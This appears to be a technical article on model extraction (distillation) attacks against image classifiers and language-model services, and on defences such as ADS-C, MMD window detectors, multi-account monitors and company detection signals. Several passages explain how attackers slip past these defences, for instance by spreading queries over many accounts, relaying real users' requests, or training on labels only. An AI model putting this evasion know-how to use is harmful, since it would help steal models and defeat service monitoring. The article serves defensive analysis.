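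Their method relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise, which involves a secret set of positions in a long string of bits. The answer for each string is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no fast method can find the secret positions from random strings and their noisy answers. Someone who can choose the strings can find the positions easily, for instance by changing one bit at a time, checking whether the answer changes, and repeating this on many strings to average out the errors. But an observer would recognise such queries and could work out the secret from the same answers.

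A covert learner disguises its chosen queries as random ones. Canetti and Karchmer require that a fast program, given only random examples, could produce a record of queries and answers that no fast observer can distinguish from the real one. Such an observer can therefore learn from the real record only what random examples would reveal. If Learning Parity with Noise is hard, covert learners exist for parity functions and for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests.

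A theorem from 2023 applies this to fast defences that look for extraction attackers in the distribution of their queries. If a strong version of the Learning Parity with Noise assumption is true, no such defence can both let honest customers use the model freely and stop attackers before they can copy it. This holds for models that a reasonably small decision tree can compute. The attacker doesn't have to adapt to the defence or know how it works.

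The theorem rules out a general guarantee for defences of this kind, but it doesn't describe a practical attack on an image classifier. Covert learners work on strings of bits, where random examples are easy to imitate. Photographs are much more structured, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other. An extension of the attack to other kinds of input still requires each position to vary independently, and covers only functions that depend on very few positions. The company can still catch attackers who send pictures unrelated to its model's task.

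### What an attacker with the right pictures still steals

An attacker who already has suitable pictures still lacks the labels, which may be the most valuable part of the data, particularly when only specialists can provide them. If a doctor charged one dollar to grade a retina image, 60,000 grades would cost 60,000 dollars, while a service at 10 dollars per thousand queries would supply them for 600 dollars. The attacker would copy the classifier's mistakes along with its correct grades. Labels for photographs of cats and dogs are much less valuable to an attacker because anyone can provide them.

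A victim's full probabilities may help an attacker little more than its top labels do. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, trained clones on the victim's own training images, using either the full probabilities or only the top labels. The CIFAR-10 clones were 81.4% accurate with probabilities and 81.6% with labels, and the CIFAR-100 clones were 47.3% and 47.0% accurate, respectively. The victims were so overconfident that their probabilities contained little information beyond the top label. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the other nine classes had a combined probability of less than one in a million.

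Raising the temperature of the answers can reveal more to an attacker. At a temperature of 4, the CIFAR-100 clone became 4.7 percentage points more accurate, but the CIFAR-10 clone became one point less accurate.

### Defences that do not look for unusual queries

If attackers and customers send the same pictures, the company gives both the same answers. It can still exploit how differently they use those answers, since a customer may need only the top label for one picture, while an attacker trains on thousands of complete answers. *Model Privacy* (2025) gives this approach some theoretical support. It finds that a company can defend its model against attackers who use certain known learning methods, such as fitting a polynomial, by adding errors to its answers that are so small that honest customers hardly notice them. The errors on different queries can depend on each other, which helps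 because independent errors tend to average out during training.

One defence of this type, from June 2025, replaces the victim model with several networks of different designs, each distilled from it. The company trains these networks by solving two nested problems. In the inner problem, a simulated attacker trains a clone on the networks' answers. In the outer problem, the company adjusts the networks to make the clone as poor as possible while keeping their answers accurate on honest users' inputs. The company simulates the attacker's queries by altering its own images, so it does not have to guess which unrelated pictures an attacker might send, as it would with the earlier ensemble defence, EDM.

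This defence makes training more complicated and requires running several networks on each query. Its protection also depends on how closely the simulated clone resembles the real one. An attacker who sends ordinary pictures should still receive mostly correct labels, because customers need correct labels for such pictures too.

ADS-C changes the service less and leaves the victim model unchanged. Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it from antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models. It works in four steps.

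1. The company trains a small proxy network to stand in for the attacker's clone. It measures how far the proxy's answers differ from the victim's on held-out data, and computes the direction in which changing the proxy's weights would increase that difference fastest.
2. It makes two fixed copies of the proxy. One has its weights moved a tiny step $\varepsilon$ in that direction, and the other has them moved the same distance the opposite way.
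3. For each query $x$ and class $y$, it compares the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ that the two copies give:
$$\Delta_y = \frac{\log p_+(y\mid x)-\log p_-(y\mid x)}{2\varepsilon}$$
A positive value means that teaching a clone to favour class $y$ on this picture would make the clone worse.
4. It adds $\lambda(x)\,\Delta_y$ to the victim's logit for each class, and returns the resulting probabilities.

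The strength $\lambda(x)$ is as large as possible without changing the top label. Let $t$ be the winning class, $g_j$ its logit gap over class $j$, and $c_j=\Delta_j-\Delta_t$ the rate at which the change closes that gap. The strength is

$$\lambda(x)=\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{g_j-m}{c_j}$$

limited to the range from 0 to a maximum $\lambda$, where $m=0.05$ is a small safety margin. Take the beagle photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for beagle, collie and pug, and suppose that the values of $\Delta$ are 0, 2 and 10. The collie limit is 2.95/2 = 1.475 and the pug limit is 3.95/10 = 0.395, so the strength is 0.395. The new logits are 4, 1.79 and 3.95, and the probabilities change from 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.485, 0.053 and 0.462. Beagle is still first, but pug is now almost as likely.

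The limit on strength is essential. When every query had the same strength of 0.5, the CIFAR-100 victim lost 12.2 percentage points of accuracy and the clone lost only 5.9. With the limit, the victim's accuracy can't fall. The table gives the results at a maximum strength of 3.

| Dataset | Victim | Clone, no defence | Clone, ADS-C | Clone trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
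| CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.1% | 47.8% | 34.5% | not reported |

The clones in the third column lost 29.6, 17.4 and 13.3 percentage points. But an attacker can avoid this loss entirely by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the labels, which ADS-C guarantees are the same as the victim's. Against an attacker who knows this, ADS-C protects the model no better than a service that returns only labels. It protects the model better against an unsuspecting attacker who trains on the full answers.

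The attacker in these tests was also fairly weak. The CIFAR-10 clone reached 81.4% against an undefended victim, even though it had all 50,000 of the victim's training pictures. Atli and colleagues' clone reached 88.2% with unrelated photographs. Their clone was a larger network already trained on ImageNet, and a real attacker would probably use one too.

ADS-C takes little compute, since each query needs only two extra passes through small networks. Its main drawback is that it makes the probabilities less useful to customers. In the beagle example, the altered probabilities make a clear answer look uncertain. Sending the same picture repeatedly doesn't help an attacker recover the original probabilities, because the service returns the same altered answer each time. Ullah and Khojasteh leave open whether an attacker could estimate the changes in some other way and subtract them.

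They also tried lifting the limit on a randomly chosen 10% of inputs, so that some top labels became false. The accuracy of clones trained only on labels then fell from 47.0% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.6% to 73.1% on CIFAR-10. The victims lost 6.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10, so on CIFAR-10 honest customers lost nearly as much accuracy as the attacker.

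## Services built on language models

A general assistant built on a language model receives questions about almost anything, so an unusual question is not evidence that someone is copying the model. Recent detectors for these services analyse groups of queries and the accounts that send them, and make little use of the model's confidence.

### Why confidence in the next word is the wrong score

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The largest of these probabilities resembles an image classifier's confidence, but it measures how certain the next token is and reveals little about the kind of query. Ordinary questions from honest customers can produce very different values. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.99 when asked for the capital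 of France, but give its first choice only 0.1 when asked for a kitten's name, because hundreds of names would do.

A rule that flags low-confidence queries could miss attackers and flag legitimate customers. Attackers usually want the skills at which a model excels, such as mathematics and coding. Many questions in these areas have only a few correct answers, so the model may be confident enough for them to pass the threshold. A customer's request for a poem might be flagged because a poem can be written in many ways, which can lower the model's confidence.

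The probability of the whole answer doesn't help because it falls with length. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of about 1% and one of 200 tokens about $4\times10^{-20}$, so a threshold would mostly flag long answers. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but the result still reflects how many ways there are to phrase the answer. The model can also compute the probability of the query's wording, which would pick out gibberish, but extraction prompts are often ordinary text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* lists Wikipedia-like passages, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions among the usual sources. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly notes that prompts asking a model to show its reasoning also have harmless uses.

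### Assistants with a narrow purpose

The classifier recipe still applies to services that sort text into a fixed list of classes, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier does.

The method might also work for an airline's assistant that should only answer questions about flights. The score would have to come from a separate topic classifier, because the assistant's own confidence has the problems described above. The company could train the classifier on past customer questions and a varied sample of other text, much as Atli and colleagues trained a separate network to screen images. The classifier would then flag a request to solve a physics problem, but it would also flag some honest questions, such as a passenger's question about how to keep insulin cold on a long flight.

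This filter would mainly protect the underlying general model. It would stop someone from using the airline's assistant to collect answers about physics or law, but it would do little against someone copying the assistant itself, who would ask about flights. Such questions are much easier to obtain than retina images.

### Comparing a window of traffic with honest traffic

The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* (June 2026) tests queries in windows of 1,500, which may come from one account or many, rather than one at a time. It checks whether the mix of topics and wording in a window differs from that of past honest traffic. A small network first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then compares the window's embeddings with those of the honest traffic using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

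In plain terms, MMD checks whether queries resemble others in their own set more than they resemble queries in the other set. Let $k(x,y)$ be a similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. For honest queries $X$ and incoming queries $Y$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(X,X)} + \overline{k(Y,Y)} - 2\,\overline{k(X,Y)}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of different queries. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among honest queries, 0.70 among incoming ones and 0.55 between the two sets. The squared MMD is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. For two windows of honest traffic, all three averages would be about 0.60 and the result about 0.

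To set its threshold, the detector compares 1,000 pairs of windows drawn only from honest traffic and takes the 95th percentile of the results. It scores a new window by its average squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) against 20 honest windows.

The tests cover 14 combinations of honest queries with attack queries from four extraction methods. The table gives the share of windows flagged, by the fraction of the window that came from an attacker. Pseudo-class energy adapts a score that outlier detectors compute from a classifier's logits, so it is the closest in the comparison to a confidence score.

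| Detector | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD was clearly the best. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries, but its false-positive rate was almost 50 times as high. Pseudo-class energy caught only 78.6% of the windows that contained nothing but attack queries. That rate is 11/14 and didn't vary between the three repetitions, which suggests that the method caught every such window in 11 combinations and none in the other three.

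MMD's false-positive rate is much lower than the 5% that a 95th-percentile threshold should give. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each new score is an average of 20 and so varies less.

MMD has difficulty detecting attacks that make up a small share of the queries in a window. If that share is $\rho$, the squared MMD is $\rho^2$ times its value for a window of attack queries alone. In the example above, it would fall from 0.20 to 0.002 at a share of 10%, and to 0.0005 at 5%. The random error in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the window's size, so when the attacker's share halves, the detector needs about four times as many queries. A detector that needs 1,500 queries at a share of 10% would need about 150,000 at 1%.

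That calculation assumes that honest traffic never changes. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* makes the same assumption in its tests, because each combination uses honest queries from the same source to set the threshold and to measure false positives. Real traffic shifts with news, holidays and school deadlines, and a larger window makes the detector more sensitive to those shifts too. Khilar ran an MMD test on real chat traffic with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but the test gave them in 11.6%. It caught a campaign of mathematics questions in 60% of weeks, one of coding questions in 32%, and one covering a broad range of instructions in 1%.

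A flagged window also gives the company little to act on. If 5% of the queries in the window come from an attacker, falsifying every answer would give false answers to 19 legitimate queries for each attack query. The company would need to find out which accounts caused the alarm.

### The October benchmark

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026) compares ten defences under common conditions, in which the attacker sees the text of each answer but not the token probabilities. Three defences, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, inspect queries before the victim model answers; SEAT looks for similar queries from the same account. Three others alter the answers to make them worse training data, and three plant signals in the answers that a clone should inherit. The tenth, DuFFin, measures how closely a suspected clone's answers to a set of test questions match the victim's.

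*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tests defences with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, as the victim. The clone starts from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and the standard attack uses 1,000 queries. The paper finds that defences vary in effectiveness from one attack to another, and that rewriting the victim's answers to remove planted signals can make the clone less capable.

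The benchmark has six attacks, but four of them take their queries from the same pool of public questions and differ only in how they train the clone on the answers. A detector that examines only the queries can't distinguish these four, so good results on all of them would amount to one success. The other two attacks generate some of their own queries, which makes them a more informative test.

### Extraction spread over many accounts

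In an October study, Khilar examined what a company can learn when an attacker uses many accounts and only the queries connect them. Khilar developed detectors on about a million real chat messages, then fixed every setting and tested them once on 17 later weeks of data. In each test, 50 attack accounts replaced honest ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week. At about 33 queries a week, a single account would take about 45 weeks to fill an MMD window of 1,500.

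The best detector, called hollowed selection, works in four steps.

1. It summarises the topics of each account's queries and measures how they deviate from the previous four weeks of traffic.
2. It compares the deviations of every pair of accounts by direction, ignoring their size.
3. It picks out the group of accounts whose deviations agree most and scores how tightly that group concentrates on a topic.
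4. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in almost all past weeks.

The table compares it with a version that picks the group by the size of the deviations as well as their direction. The thresholds were set to target false alarms in 1% of weeks.

| Traffic | Size and direction | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Honest traffic (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics questions from a public dataset | 86% | 100% |
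| The same, half of it ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| The campaign hardest to detect in theory | 0% | 4% |
| Randomly chosen prompts from real users | 0% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark test run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |

In the development weeks, detectors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns, so pooling the accounts made a large difference. But the last row shows that a customer who tests the model on a standard set of mathematics problems from ten accounts sets off the alarm as often as an attacker does, because both send many similar questions that most users don't ask. Khilar concludes that the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic but can't establish whether anyone is copying the model. An alarm would therefore have to lead to a human review before the service bans anyone or gives false answers.

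Khilar proves a limit on the detection rate of any such monitor, related to the total variation bound for single queries. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks, the detection rate is at most $\alpha/\pi$. For example, if such a group appears in 5% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in 1%, it can catch the campaign in at most 20% of weeks.

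The results also depend on attackers holding a large share of the monitored accounts, which was 14% to 50% in these tests. On a service with 100,000 accounts, an attacker with 50 would hold only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. Hollowed selection's detection rate also fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign was already under way in the weeks used to set the threshold. A company can reduce this risk by keeping an older, fixed set of reference data alongside the recent one.

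Attackers who avoided detection collected less useful training data. Khilar trained a small language model, which at first solved 3.5% of school mathematics problems, on the answers that each campaign would collect. With 3,000 queries, an easily detected campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best undetected one raised it by 4.4. The 4.4-point gain is only a rough guide, because it amounts to about 18 problems out of 400 for a single small model. Early detection also has limited value, because in the median case the monitor caught the dataset campaign in its first week, by which time the clone had already gained 8.8 points.

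A different model, which already had some of the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and nothing more from 900. An attacker starting with such a model could finish before any monitor had seen enough queries to judge.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

AI companies usually call extraction from a language model a distillation attack. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of such attacks. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

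Anthropic made further accusations in a September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Khilar describes another campaign from the report, in which a relay forwarded real customers' requests.

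| Campaign, as reported by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 3,500 | about 43,000 |
| Relay, over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |

Judging by the averages, volume alone could have exposed an account in the second campaign, which sent several hundred queries a day. That was also enough to fill an MMD window in about three days, whereas the average account in the first campaign never sent enough to fill one. The relay's accounts each sent about six queries a day, and the queries came from real users. If a relay's traffic matches that of ordinary customers, Khilar's limit applies and the relay can't be detected from its queries alone.

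In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory about distillation attacks on American AI companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

On 30 September OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer and which OpenAI keeps hidden. OpenAI first observed the activity in early July and described it as "consistent with adversarial distillation". It linked a core group of the accounts involved to Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI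 offered no hard evidence for the link.

China's government has rejected such claims. When the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported.

### The signals that companies use

Anthropic's February post gives the most detail about detection. Anthropic identified the companies behind the campaigns mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and other traces of their infrastructure. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also examines the content of queries, but mostly by looking at many queries together. It gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is unremarkable on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

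OpenAI published more about its methods in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands in a week. In internal tests, six AI models tried to extract information while the defending model judged whether each question was ordinary.

| Source | Signals in the queries | Signals in accounts and traffic |
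|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Repetitive prompts, focus on a few valuable skills, requests for step-by-step reasoning | IP addresses, metadata, payment methods, timing, volume |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Anomalous or malicious prompts | Heavy use for the type of subscription, new accounts at maximum use immediately, traffic on the scale of a large business |
| OpenAI | Attempts to extract protected reasoning | Networks of linked accounts |

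CyberInsider adds round-the-clock activity and accounts shared across several IP addresses to the advisory's list of signals. None of these signals measures the model's confidence in its answer. Most concern the accounts, which fits Khilar's finding that detection works better when queries are combined with other evidence. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's full set of accounts, but it had been told the campaign's size, and its thresholds were set on the same weeks used to test it.

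The published cases include only campaigns that a company noticed, so they can't show how well the signals work overall. An attacker who used separate payment methods and varied prompts might not appear in them.

The advisory recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Adaptive Misinformation also alters answers, but it decides when to do so by a confidence threshold rather than by evidence about accounts. Under either method, honest customers flagged by mistake would receive altered answers, and CyberInsider reports that the agencies suggest the measure only for high-confidence cases of suspected copying. The advisory also warns that the accused companies may notice the changes because they check the quality of the answers they collect.

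### Classifiers for requests to reveal reasoning

A classifier that judges single requests can still work well if attackers want something that ordinary customers rarely request, such as the model's hidden reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained clones on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A clone trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The full reasoning is therefore more useful to an attacker, but a clone can still learn a lot from the summaries.

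Anthropic now blocks attempts to obtain this reasoning with a two-stage classifier that has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and it restricts which accounts and models can read or edit earlier reasoning. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. This is the combined effect of several measures, not the classifier's detection rate. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It doesn't cover ordinary answers, which attackers can still collect and train on.

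The classifier's low false-positive rate greatly increases the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 1% of a million daily requests are attempts to extract reasoning and the classifier catches 90% of them. It would block 9,000 attack requests and at most 990 honest ones, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. With the same share of attacks, only 6% of the confidence threshold's flags on CIFAR-10 were correct. Customers whose honest requests are blocked would still get no answer, and according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic can charge them for those requests.
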